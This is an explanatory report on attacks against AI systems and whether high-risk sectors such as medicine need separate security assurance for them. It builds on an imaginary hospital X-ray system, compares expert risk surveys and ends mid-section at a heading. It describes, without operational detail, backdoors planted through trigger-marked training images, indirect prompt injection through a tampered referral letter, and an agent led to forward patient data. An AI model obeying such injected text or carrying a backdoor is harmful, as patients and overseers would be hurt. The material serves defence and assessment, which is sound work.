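# Attacks on AI systems and the case for separate quality assurance in high-risk sectors

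## What an attack on an AI system is, and what quality assurance means

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it give wrong results, stop it from working, or extract information that its owner wants to keep private. Most current AI systems use machine learning, which means they derive their behaviour from example data rather than from rules written by programmers, and store it in numerical parameters. This gives attackers options that older software does not: they can target the training examples or the parameters, or craft inputs that exploit what the system has learned. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies such attacks.

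High-risk sectors are fields such as medicine, transport and critical infrastructure, where a system's failure can seriously harm health, safety or rights. They already have quality assurance, which is the planned testing, review, audit and monitoring that give justified confidence that a system meets its requirements. It is an open question whether this assurance deals with attacks on AI, or whether AI in these sectors needs its own security assurance.

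### One hospital system, from first data to latest update

An imaginary hospital uses AI on chest X-rays. An image classifier examines each new X-ray and moves the ones that look urgent to the top of the radiologists' list. A language model that accepts images as well as text then drafts the report, and a radiologist corrects and signs it. Real hospitals run similar systems. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied 11,980 readings in live care in which radiologists worked from AI drafts. Documentation efficiency was 15.5% better with the drafts, and radiologists' ratings of clinical accuracy did not change. The team also analysed automatic flagging of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on 97,651 radiographs and reported that the system found the cases needing action quickly and with high accuracy. All these results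 come from ordinary use, without an attacker.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers both halves of the hospital's system. It has one branch for predictive AI, which assigns labels or values to inputs as the X-ray classifier does, and another for generative AI, which produces text or images. Each branch sorts attacks by the stage at which they enter, what the attacker controls and knows, and the attacker's goal. The goal may be to make the system unavailable, corrupt its results or expose private information. For generative systems, it may also be to get round the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce.

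**Data collection.** The classifier learns from old X-rays that radiologists have labelled, for example as "urgent" or "normal". In data poisoning, which happens at this stage, an attacker inserts or changes training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attack may make the classifier useless in general, or make it fail only on a few cases the attacker has chosen. Some poisoning attacks work even when the attacker cannot change the labels. The drafting model is more exposed because developers of large language models collect data from many public websites, some of which an outsider may control.

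**Training.** A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose some of the training X-rays have a small white square in one corner, and all of these are labelled "normal". The finished classifier may then rate any X-ray with the square as normal while classifying every other image correctly, so testing it on ordinary X-rays would not reveal the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input.

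An attacker can also compromise a model without touching the hospital's data. Vendors often build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained. A malicious supplier can plant a backdoor by changing that model's parameters directly, which is known as model poisoning. Researchers have found that such backdoors can survive fine-tuning, the further training a buyer does to adapt the model to a particular task.

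**Deployment.** Once the system is in use, an attacker can manipulate its inputs. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is often too slight for a person to see. In the hospital, the attacker would have to gain access to the image between the scanner and the classifier. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker submits inputs that force unusually heavy computation, to slow the system rather than make it less accurate. Delays can do as much harm as wrong answers when the system is meant to find urgent cases quickly.

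The drafting model receives text along with the X-ray, such as a referral letter and earlier notes, which exposes it to prompt injection. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model takes in instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text from a web form runs as a database command. The injection is direct when the attacker is the system's own user. It is indirect when a third party plants the text in a document, web page or message, for example by tampering with the referral letter, and the user, here the radiologist, is then often the one harmed.

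Extraction and privacy attacks also belong to this stage. The attacker queries a model to copy it or to recover information about its training data. Exact copying is impossible, according to work cited in the NIST taxonomy, so attackers aim for a substitute that performs about as well. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (Shen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on a model that writes radiology reports. The researchers queried the model with ordinary public photographs and, in experiments on two radiology datasets, reproduced its function without access to medical data. This matters for the hospital's vendor, which might otherwise assume that the scarcity of medical images protects its model.

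An attacker who copies a model can resell it or use it to practise other attacks. A membership-inference attack tests whether a particular record was in the training data. A positive result for a person's X-ray may reveal that the person was a patient.

The vendor retrains the models from time to time, perhaps on the hospital's new images and the radiologists' corrections. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, includes this return of data from daily operation to training in its general picture of an AI system. Each update gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data. It also makes earlier test results out of date, because they cover the previous version of the model and the attacks known at the time.

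The boundaries between these classes are partly a matter of convention, so two documents can list different numbers of attack types while covering the same attacks. Kiribuchi and colleagues criticize the NIST taxonomy for giving model poisoning three separate identifiers, and for having two entries, indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs", that describe the same attacks from different angles. They sort attacks by technique instead and list eleven types.

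### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and accidents

Everything described so far is an attack on an AI system. Criminals can also attack with AI, by using a language model to write a convincing email that obtains a radiologist's password, or have the attack carried out by AI, by letting an AI program attack the hospital's network. The target in these cases need not contain any AI. The draft Cyber AI Profile, which NIST opened for comment until January 30, 2026, has separate focus areas for securing AI systems, thwarting attacks that AI makes possible, and using AI in defence.

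An attack on AI can become an attack by AI. An agent is a program that lets a model take actions, such as running code or sending messages, in pursuit of a goal. If the hospital's drafting model could send email, an injected instruction might make it forward patient data or pass the same instruction to other systems.

AI systems can fail by accident, without an attacker. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* warns that fully automated systems for reporting X-rays occasionally state things that are wrong or leave findings out, so a radiologist has to review their reports. Researchers can measure such errors without simulating an attack. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three thoracic radiologists grade reports from five models and from human radiologists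 without knowing which was which. One of the four criteria was hallucination, or content the model made up. Researchers can learn a good deal about accidental errors from such a test, but it was not designed to find a backdoor.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and AI security as resilience against intentional attack. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message, and the receiver will notice if noise has changed the text. But someone who changes the text deliberately can compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against an adversary requires cryptography with a secret key.

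A system can have either property without the other. The paper's examples are a vehicle that drives safely until someone hacks it and a medical system that keeps its data secure but gives biased results. Each kind of failure can also lead to the other, since a hijacked car may crash and an attacker can exploit a known bias.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. Kiribuchi and colleagues treat AI security as a part of AI safety, and some international reports count malicious use as a safety problem. The narrower senses are more convenient for discussing assurance because, as *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) observes, safety and security often call for different expertise and methods. One difficulty with any definition based on intent is that a missed pneumothorax looks the same in the patient's record whether the model erred without interference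 or somebody altered the image.

### The model and the software around it

The hospital's system also has servers, passwords, a network and an image archive. If criminals encrypt the archive and demand a ransom, the AI stops working, but the same attack would work equally well on a system without a model. An AI-specific attack is a deliberate attack that works through a model's training data, inputs, outputs or learned parameters, rather than through an ordinary software flaw. Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy in much the same way and leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity.

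The distinction is harder to apply than to state. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a study the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned from Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, labels a vulnerability as AI if it arises only because AI is present, and as software if it would exist with or without AI. A vulnerability that can come from either source gets both labels. Of the 32 vulnerabilities in the study's tables, 11 have only the AI label, 6 have only the software label and 15 have both.

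Poor input validation appears twice, once as a software flaw that lets an attacker manipulate database queries and once as an AI flaw that lets an attacker inject instructions into a model. The labelling is not always convincing, since insider threats are labelled only as an AI problem although they existed before machine learning. The totals are best read as a sign of how much the two categories overlap.

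Part of the overlap comes from attacks with several steps. Somebody who steals a password, enters the hospital's database and changes the labels on the training images is using an ordinary method of intrusion to cause an AI-specific effect. Better password protection would have stopped this attacker, but it would not repair a model already trained on the false labels.

### Threat models and access

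How secure the hospital's system is depends on who might attack it. A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A patient trying to support a false insurance claim might know nothing about the classifier but be able to alter one image. A dishonest engineer at the vendor might know everything about it and be able to change the training code.

In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals, while in a black-box attack they see only its outputs, typically by sending queries and collecting the answers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case. White-box attacks are often also adaptive, meaning they are designed with knowledge of the defence they have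 to beat.

Black-box attacks are closer than white-box attacks to what an outsider could attempt. But the gap can be narrower than it looks, because some attacks developed on a model with public parameters also work on closed models.

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated threat model. The rate means very little without the threat model. For example, if nine out of ten altered X-rays fool a classifier whose parameters the attacker can read, that result doesn't show how well an outsider limited to twenty queries would do.

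### The vocabulary of assurance

*Verification* is checking whether a system meets its written specification. If the specification requires the classifier to flag at least 95 of every 100 pneumothoraces in an agreed set of test images, verification means running the classifier on those images and counting how many it flags. *Validation* is checking whether the system serves its intended purpose where it will be used. For the classifier, that means checking whether urgent patients are seen sooner in this hospital, with its scanners and its staff. A classifier with a backdoor could pass both. Verification covers attacks only if the specification requires resistance to them.

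An *audit* is a systematic examination of records and practices against set criteria. An auditor, who may work for the vendor or an outside body, might check whether the vendor can show where every training image came from. *Certification* is a formal statement, normally from an independent body, that a product, an organisation or a person meets named requirements. *Conformity assessment* is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the law of the sector, the product's maker or an outside body may carry it out, so a product can pass without any outsider examining it.

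*Red teaming*, testing in which people or programs play the attacker, is a technique that can supply evidence for any of these.

### What "separate" can mean

People who call for separate quality assurance for AI security may have any of four things in mind.

- **Separate tests.** The vendor tests the X-ray system against poisoned data, adversarial examples and injected instructions, in addition to measuring its accuracy on ordinary cases. The hospital's existing quality team could run these tests and file the results with the rest.
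- **Separately trained staff.** People with training in adversarial machine learning design the tests and judge the results. They may still work for the vendor, or for the body that already assesses its products.
- **A separate assessor.** An organisation other than the one that examines the rest of the device examines its resistance to attack.
- **A separate certificate.** The system needs its own document attesting to AI security before the hospital may use it, on top of the approval it needs as a medical device.

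These choices are largely independent. A regulator could require attack tests within the existing approval without issuing a separate certificate. It could also require specialist staff and leave the choice of assessor unchanged. A separate certificate would not require a new assessor either, since the body that approves the device could issue the certificate too.

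## Risk surveys: where cyber risk ranks and what the rankings measure

How much assurance a danger deserves depends partly on how serious it is compared with other dangers. Several organisations publish yearly risk rankings based on surveys of experts and managers, and both cyber risk and AI mostly rank high in those for 2026. These rankings are weaker evidence for stricter security checks on AI than they appear, because AI comes first in one and 30th in another, and hardly any of the surveys asked about attacks on AI systems as such.

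The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks 33 global risks, from inflation to armed conflict, over three periods. The insurer Allianz's *Risk Barometer* (2026) surveys which risks matter most to companies. The *Future Risks Report* (2026) from AXA, another insurer, covers threats to society over the next five to ten years. Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026), a news report on the AXA survey, lists the AXA experts' top risks in order.

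| Survey and period | Respondents | Question | Cyber risk | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | 1,302 leaders and experts | Which one of 33 risks is most likely to present a material global crisis? | 9th (3%) | 8th (4%) |
| World Economic Forum, two years | 1,105 of them | How severe is each risk, from 1 to 7? | 6th | 30th |
| World Economic Forum, ten years | 1,105 of them | How severe is each risk, from 1 to 7? | 8th | 5th |
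| Allianz, 2026 | 3,338 customers, brokers and risk professionals | Which risks, up to three, are most important for your industry? | 1st (42%) | 2nd (32%) |
| AXA, five to ten years | 4,345 experts, mostly AXA's own | Which five of 20 risks could affect society most? | 4th | 1st |

### Votes and averages

The World Economic Forum received 1,564 responses between August 12 and September 22, 2025, and used 1,302 of them after removing repeat submissions and responses completed in less than two minutes. Each respondent chose a single risk for the 2026 ranking, which orders risks by the number of people who chose them. About 39 people (3%) chose cyber insecurity, and about 52 chose adverse outcomes of AI technologies. Geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against rivals) ranked first, with about 234.

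With so few votes, the exact positions mean little. The Forum rounds its percentages, so 3% could mean 33 to 45 people and 4% could mean 46 to 58. Eighth and ninth place may be a single vote apart. The Forum also recruits respondents from its own network rather than at random, and no standard formula gives the error that this adds. Even with a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error around 3% would be about 0.9 percentage points either way, enough to move cyber insecurity anywhere between roughly 7th and 17th place.

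For the two longer periods, the Forum instead asked respondents to score the likely impact of each risk from 1 (low) to 7 (high), then ranked the risks by their simple average scores. Fewer people took part, with 1,105 scoring at least one risk.

A vote and an average score can rank risks in opposite orders, even when both reflect the same opinions. Suppose 100 people judge two risks. Four of them think risk A is the worst in the world and score it 7, while the other 96 score it 3. Everyone scores risk B at 5, but nobody thinks it is the worst. Risk A gets four votes to risk B's none, but averages only 3.16 against 5 for risk B. Something similar may explain why AI ranked 8th for 2026 and 30th over two years.

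The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents may have ranked harm from AI 30th over the next two years because they see it as still distant, or because they count it as part of more immediate risks such as armed conflict and disinformation. The first explanation fits AI's rise to 5th place over ten years, the largest rise of any risk between the two periods. If the second is right, however, the two-year rank is a poor measure of how dangerous respondents think AI will be in that period, because they recorded some of their concern under other headings.

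Allianz let each respondent name up to three risks, so its percentages add up to more than 100. Its 42% for cyber incidents therefore can't be compared directly with the Forum's 3%. A manager who considers cyber incidents only the third most important risk still counts in full towards the 42%, but would have added nothing to the 3%.

### What falls under "cyber" and "AI"

The World Economic Forum defines cyber insecurity as "the state of vulnerability in digital systems" that criminals or other malicious actors can exploit. Its examples include ransomware, data theft, online fraud and espionage. It defines adverse outcomes of AI technologies as "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI" for people, businesses, ecosystems or economies.

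An attack on an AI system fits both definitions. If someone tampered with a hospital's X-rays so that its classifier missed collapsed lungs, one respondent could count this as cyber insecurity, because the attacker exploited a weakness in a digital system. Another could count it as an adverse outcome of AI. If the target were the control system of a power grid, a third could choose disruptions to critical infrastructure, a separate risk that ranked 15th for 2026 and whose definition lists cyberattacks among the causes.

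Both categories also cover many risks other than attacks on AI, such as ordinary ransomware under cyber insecurity and job losses under AI. A respondent who ranks cyber insecurity first may be thinking of poisoned training data or stolen passwords, and the result does not show which. The ranking therefore cannot measure concern about attacks on AI.

The Forum's chapter on AI deals mainly with lost jobs, loss of human purpose and military use. It mentions data poisoning as a covert way for an adversary to undermine military AI systems.

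The insurers' surveys have the same problem. Ludovic Subran, chief economist at Allianz, attributes the concern about AI to unreliable systems, poor data, a shortage of skilled staff, and new questions of liability over biased models or misused intellectual property. Most of these problems don't involve an attacker. His colleague Michael Bruch, discussing cyber risk, says AI is strengthening existing threats and enlarging the attack surface, the number of points where an attacker can try to get in. On that reading, some of the worry about attacks on AI is counted in Allianz's 42% for cyber incidents rather than its 32% for AI.

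AXA asked respondents who had chosen AI and big data as a risk what worried them about it. According to Infobae, 34% of both the experts and the general public cited human rights, bias and the misuse of data. Jobs came next, at 28% of experts and 30% of the public, followed by the difficulty of explaining how an AI system reaches its decisions. *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années* (2026), an article on the survey in the magazine L'ADN, adds that AXA describes fraud and identity theft that generative AI has made more sophisticated. These attacks use AI rather than target it, so testing the hospital's classifier against altered images would not stop them.

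### Comparing one year with the next

Cyber insecurity and adverse outcomes of AI both entered the top ten risks for the current year in the 2026 edition of the World Economic Forum's survey. Adverse outcomes of AI also rose from 6th to 5th on the ten-year list. The Forum had renamed the cyber category from "Cyber espionage and warfare" to make the risk clearer to respondents, so its higher ranking may not reflect growing alarm.

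The Forum says the underlying concept stayed broadly the same, but the old label suggests spies and armies, and a manager worried about ransomware or online fraud may not have realised that it covered those risks. The new label alone could therefore account for some of the rise. The Forum reports no such change to the AI category, so its one-place move is easier to interpret, though small.

The Forum separately surveys more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies, who each pick the five biggest threats to their own country from a list of 34 risks. The list includes both "cyber insecurity" and "cyber warfare", so a leader worried about digital attacks has to choose between them or use two of the five picks, and either choice affects where each one ranks.

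AXA's list changed more than the Forum's. In AXA's *Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), experts ranked cybersecurity third and AI fourth. A year later, AI was first and cybersecurity fourth. L'ADN advises caution about these changes in rank because AXA revised both its panel of experts and its list of risks between the two surveys. The earlier survey offered 25 risks, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), and the later one offered 20. Changing the list can reorder the remaining risks even if nobody's opinion changes, because respondents who would have chosen a removed risk choose another.

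Such rankings are sensitive to public attention. Earlier in the same series, AXA's experts moved AI from 14th to 4th in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and kept it there for three years. L'ADN attributes the rise to generative AI entering daily life and people becoming aware of its risks. A rank can rise this way without any change in how often AI systems fail or are attacked.

The steepest recent climb is in Allianz's survey, where AI rose from 10th to 2nd in a year. A high ranking doesn't necessarily mean that respondents oppose wider use of AI, since close to half of them thought it was bringing their industry more benefits than risks and only a fifth thought the opposite.

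### Are AI vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk?

The World Economic Forum's yearly cybersecurity survey is closer to the subject because it treats AI vulnerabilities as a separate cyber risk. *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the "fastest-growing cyber risk" of 2025.

According to a chart in the same publication, the World Economic Forum asked respondents whether they thought each of several cyber risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same over the past year. For AI vulnerabilities, 87% said the risk had increased, the largest share for any risk on the list, followed by cyber-enabled fraud and phishing at 77%. Someone who thought a risk had risen by a tenth would have given the same answer as someone who thought it had risen tenfold, so these percentages don't show which risk respondents thought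 had grown fastest.

The World Economic Forum's press release, *Cyber-Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats* (2026), gives another version of the finding, that 87% of respondents "experienced" rising AI-related vulnerabilities. This is closer to the survey question but still too strong. Respondents were giving an opinion about a trend, not reporting something that had happened to their own organisation, so the accurate statement is that 87% thought the risk had increased.

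It also matters who answered the survey. Respondents include chief executives and chief information security officers, who are responsible for an organisation's digital defences, and their employers range in size from 1,000 staff or fewer to more than 100,000. In a summary, the World Economic Forum (2026) reports that chief executives put fraud first and have turned their attention towards newer risks, including AI vulnerabilities, while security officers remain more concerned about ransomware and the resilience of their supply chains. A survey with more security officers might well have produced a different ranking.

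"AI-related vulnerabilities" is a broad term, but answers to another question suggest what respondents associate with it. For 2026, 34% chose data leaks as their main concern with generative AI, and 29% chose the growing capabilities of adversaries. The previous year, 47% chose adversaries' capabilities and 22% chose leaks. The concern about adversaries is largely about attacks that use AI. A leak may occur because someone extracts training data from a model or because an employee pastes a patient's record into a chatbot. The World Economic Forum stresses unintended exposure in its comments on the result, but also mentions misuse.

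The Outlook also claims that AI systems create "novel vulnerabilities that traditional controls were not designed to address", which is central to the case for separate assurance. This is the Forum's own judgement. No survey question tested it, so the 87% figure does not support it.

The survey's figures on what organisations do are more useful here than its figures on what they fear. The share with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026, made up of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once. About a third still have no such process. Since vendors retrain their models, the Forum is right to count the 40% with periodic reviews as progress.

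It is hard to say how much progress this represents, because the organisations were reporting on themselves and a "process" could mean weeks of attempts to fool the model or a form that the vendor fills in. If different organisations answered in the two years, some of the rise may reflect who took part. In the same survey, 71% of organisations that consider themselves highly resilient regularly review their AI tools, compared with 20% of those that consider themselves insufficiently resilient. This doesn't show that the reviews made them resilient, because an organisation with money for a large security team would be likely to review its tools and to be resilient anyway.

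Some of the most worrying figures for critical infrastructure are about operational technology rather than AI. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, for example in a power station or a factory. Only 16% of organisations that use it report its security problems to the board, and only 20% have a dedicated security team for it. An operator that does neither could test its AI models thoroughly against attacks and still leave the machinery around them poorly protected.

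### An expert panel with a separate category for AI security

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did treat the security of AI systems as a separate risk. The study surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and reasons after each round, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

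The experts considered 24 risks from a catalogue built on 74 earlier frameworks. One of the risks, "AI security vulnerabilities", is separate from "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers people who use AI to attack others, for example by writing malware.

To rate the severity of a risk over the next five years, each expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. An expert who put 10 points on each of the two lowest levels, 25 on the third, 35 on the fourth and 20 on the fifth would have given the risk an expected severity of 3.45. This method records more of an expert's uncertainty than a single score does, including how likely the expert thinks the worst outcome is.

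Weapons and cyberattacks ranked among the five most severe risks, with an average of 3.49 and a 21% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies add no new safeguards. They also came first, with 26.8%, when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most. AI security vulnerabilities were outside the top five in both rankings. The panel therefore worried more about attacks using AI than about weaknesses in AI systems. This is only a relative judgement, because the panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with pragmatic safeguards.

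Here too, the order depended on the question, although the list of risks was the same. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 8th when experts named their top concerns and 20th when they rated severity, possibly because all the experts could name any risk as a concern but each rated severity only for the risks they knew about.

The panel also rated how vulnerable 14 economic sectors are to each risk. It rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable overall. For finance, Saeri and colleagues mention AI security vulnerabilities, fraud and failures of AI systems. For health care, they highlight loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI, which can all arise without an attack. The panel thought suppliers of computing power and data were exposed to only a few risks, including security vulnerabilities.

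These ratings offer some support for treating sectors differently, but they do not show that AI security matters most in medicine. The experts considered how much companies, users and other groups depend on AI and how badly each would suffer if something went wrong. The ratings do not measure how good a sector's existing controls are, so a hospital could score high on both dependence and harm and already have adequate checks.

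The absolute numbers warrant caution. The team could track responses for 826 of the people it invited, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues also point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do.

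The study has a more basic limit for the question of assurance, because the team asked what could go wrong and who should deal with it, but not which measures would work or what they would cost. An expert could consider AI security vulnerabilities a grave danger and still believe the people who already inspect medical devices should test for them.

### Beliefs about risk as evidence

Each survey is good evidence of what its respondents believe, but the groups surveyed have little in common. For the Forum's global ranking, 38% of respondents came from business, 24% from universities and research bodies, and 10% from governments. More than half live in Europe or North America. L'ADN reports that 89% of AXA's "experts" work for AXA. Allianz surveys customers and brokers along with its own underwriters and claims specialists. People in insurance think about who will pay when something goes wrong,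 so Allianz's emphasis on liability when discussing AI is unsurprising. None of these surveys was designed to question the people who run AI systems in hospitals, on railways or in power networks.

According to Infobae, AXA warns that its survey measures perceptions, and that conflict in the Middle East, fears about Ebola and hantavirus, and heatwaves in western Europe may have influenced them. AXA's fieldwork took place in May and June 2026, more than six months after the Forum's and Allianz's, which may partly explain why AI ranks higher in AXA's survey.

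Of the experts in AXA's survey who chose AI as a major risk, only 9% thought public authorities were well prepared for it, and in Europe only 3% did. Experts considered stronger regulation (40%) and better frameworks for governing risk (36%) the most useful measures. Supporters of stricter rules can fairly cite these figures as evidence that risk professionals have little confidence in the authorities. But the respondents were thinking about AI as a whole, especially its effects on human rights and jobs, and stronger regulation could mean privacy law or rules on hiring.

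Regulators and companies can reasonably use rankings to decide what to look into first. For example, the finding that about a third of organisations deploy AI tools without any security check would justify asking hospitals whether they are among them. Rankings don't establish how often attacks succeed or how much harm they do, and incident counts and interviews with practitioners are more direct evidence of both. A low rank doesn't prove safety either, because survey respondents won't mention a problem that nobody has noticed, such as a backdoor in a classifier.

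A survey could help more in choosing between assurance regimes if it listed attacks on AI systems separately from attacks that use AI and from accidental failures. It would also have to ask the people responsible for these systems whether their current tests would detect an attack on them, and how they know.

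## Theoretical arguments for and against treating AI attacks as a distinct category

Surveys can measure how much people worry about attacks on AI, but not whether these attacks differ from other computer attacks in a way that calls for different assurance. That question is partly theoretical, and the answer depends on whether the difference is one of degree or of kind. If the usual security measures work on AI but less well or at a higher cost, the difference is one of degree, and an existing quality team can handle it by doing more of what it already does. If a measure that security engineers rely on has no equivalent for a trained model, the difference is one of kind, and the case for developing new methods is much stronger.

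### The case that computer security already covers AI

Computer security traditionally has three aims: confidentiality (keeping information from people who should not have it), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping systems working). Lin and colleagues define AI security by the same three aims. In the imaginary hospital, copying the report-writing model breaches confidentiality, poisoning the classifier's training images breaches integrity, and slowing the classifier down breaches availability. Getting round the limits on what a generative model will produce is harder to classify. NIST's taxonomy lists it as a separate goal, but it is arguably also a breach of integrity.

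Attacks on AI mostly cause familiar kinds of harm, but familiar checks may not catch them. For example, a referral letter could contain hidden instructions that cause a model to draft an incorrect report. A check for tampering would find nothing, because the letter arrives exactly as its author wrote it and the model's files are unchanged.

Another argument against a separate category is that security engineers already manage problems that have no permanent fix. Spam is the usual example, since filters need constant updating. But many spam filters are trained classifiers, and *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) cites attacks on them from 2004 and 2005 as early work in the field. So although spam shows that people can manage an AI weakness for decades, it doesn't show that other software has the same weakness.

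Social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving an attacker access or information, is a better comparison. Training can't make every employee immune to a persuasive phone call, so organisations limit what any one employee can do. They could limit a model in the same way. But an attacker has a greater advantage against a model than against an employee. Someone with a copy of the model can practise on it in private as often as they like, which they can't do with a person, and a trick that works on the copy will probably work at every hospital running the same version.

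The most convincing argument against a separate category is that a secure system can contain insecure parts. Evtimov and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Washington examined deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. They applied the security principle of work factor, under which defenders don't need perfect protection if an attack takes more effort than it is worth.

Even with full knowledge of the software and the models, attackers in the study seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so a system could stop answering after several suspicious inputs as a defence. Attackers who had to fool a camera with a physical object faced far more work than those who could replace the digital image. In video, such objects often worked in one frame and failed in the next, so disagreement between frames could serve as a warning. Many of the vulnerabilities found in the study were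 in ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models, and more accurate models would not have removed them.

This evidence comes from one company's experience, includes no published figures, and predates AI agents built on language models. The general argument is still good, but it has a limit in high-risk sectors, because isolation only restricts what a compromised component can access, and a classifier can do harm through its output alone. If the classifier ranks a scan of a collapsed lung last, the radiologist sees it too late. The hospital needs another check to catch that error, such as a second model or a rule that someone looks at every image within an hour.

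### A weakness with no faulty line of code

Developers can usually trace a security flaw in ordinary software to specific lines of code. They correct those lines and release a patch, and most of the program works as before. A trained classifier has no such lines to correct, because its answer depends on a very large number of parameters together, none of which is wrong by itself. The vendor can retrain it to handle one group of images better, but that may change its answers on others.

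Evtimov and colleagues found that several standard security practices are harder to apply to AI models. Engineers normally test software in small units, but the smallest unit here is the entire model. Publishing a design normally helps outsiders find its flaws, but publishing a model's parameters also gives attackers the most efficient way to compute adversarial examples. Updating was slow because some systems used stored outputs from an older model, and engineers had to keep that model running alongside its replacement until they had collected enough new data. Known weaknesses therefore stayed in use for long periods.

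The same team acknowledges that these difficulties are not unique to AI. Large conventional programs can be nearly impossible to understand, some of their bugs appear only occasionally, and a flaw in a program's overall design may not be traceable to any one line of code. The team also found a partial substitute for patching the model, which is to put separate defences in front of it that engineers can update quickly.

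A defence of this sort has to recognise bad inputs, which is hard when nobody can say exactly what a valid input is. For instance, a voice-command system should reject recordings, but the standard data set for detecting them had only 18,000 utterances, while the one for transcription had more than 65,000. If the defence is itself a trained model, attackers may be able to fool it too.

The missing line of code is therefore a difference of degree, but the missing specification is closer to a difference of kind. A programmer can state what a dose calculator should return for every permitted weight and age, and a reviewer can compare the code with that statement. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a collapsed lung, which is why the vendor used machine learning. Without a complete definition of the right answer, a reviewer can only check the model against examples.

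### Typical inputs and worst-case inputs

*Accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted change to the input, such as every change that shifts each pixel value by at most a set amount. Robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy, because leaving the input unchanged is also permitted.

Testers can rarely try every permitted change, so they run an attack and measure the share of inputs that the model still gets right. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) calls this share adversarial accuracy. It equals accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate, where the success rate covers only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model gets 90% of images right and an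 attack fools it on 80% of those, its adversarial accuracy is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Its robust accuracy could be lower still, because a better attack might fool it more often. Certified robustness gives a lower bound on robust accuracy.

A simple model shows how much accuracy and robust accuracy can differ. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, each between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose a positive score means "urgent", a negative score means "normal", and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01.

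An attacker now changes every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the values with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change moves the score by only about 0.00004, but they all push in the same direction:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

An image that scored 3 would now score about −2.9, and the classifier would call it normal. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, they would typically shift the score by about 0.015, a shift nearly 400 times smaller. A tester who added random noise to thousands of images would see the scores barely move and could easily conclude that the classifier was stable.

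How much a shift of 5.9 matters depends on how far typical scores are from zero, and modern image classifiers are not linear. The example explains only how tiny changes can add up to a large one, and why someone has to search for the right combination.

Security testers already look for the worst input when they feed many malformed files to conventional programs to make them fail. This search would be new to a quality team that measures accuracy only on representative patients, but familiar to the hospital's security staff. The problem is much harder for AI, though the difference is one of degree, because a conventional program can often reject a malformed file as too long or wrongly formatted, whereas an altered X-ray is still a valid image.

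Robust accuracy also has a weakness as a measure. Evtimov and colleagues argue that most real attackers cannot make tiny changes to individual pixels and have no reason to keep their changes small when something cruder works. They cite an attack in which researchers projected false road signs and lane markings to mislead a car. A high score against small pixel changes would not show whether a system could resist that attack.

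### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

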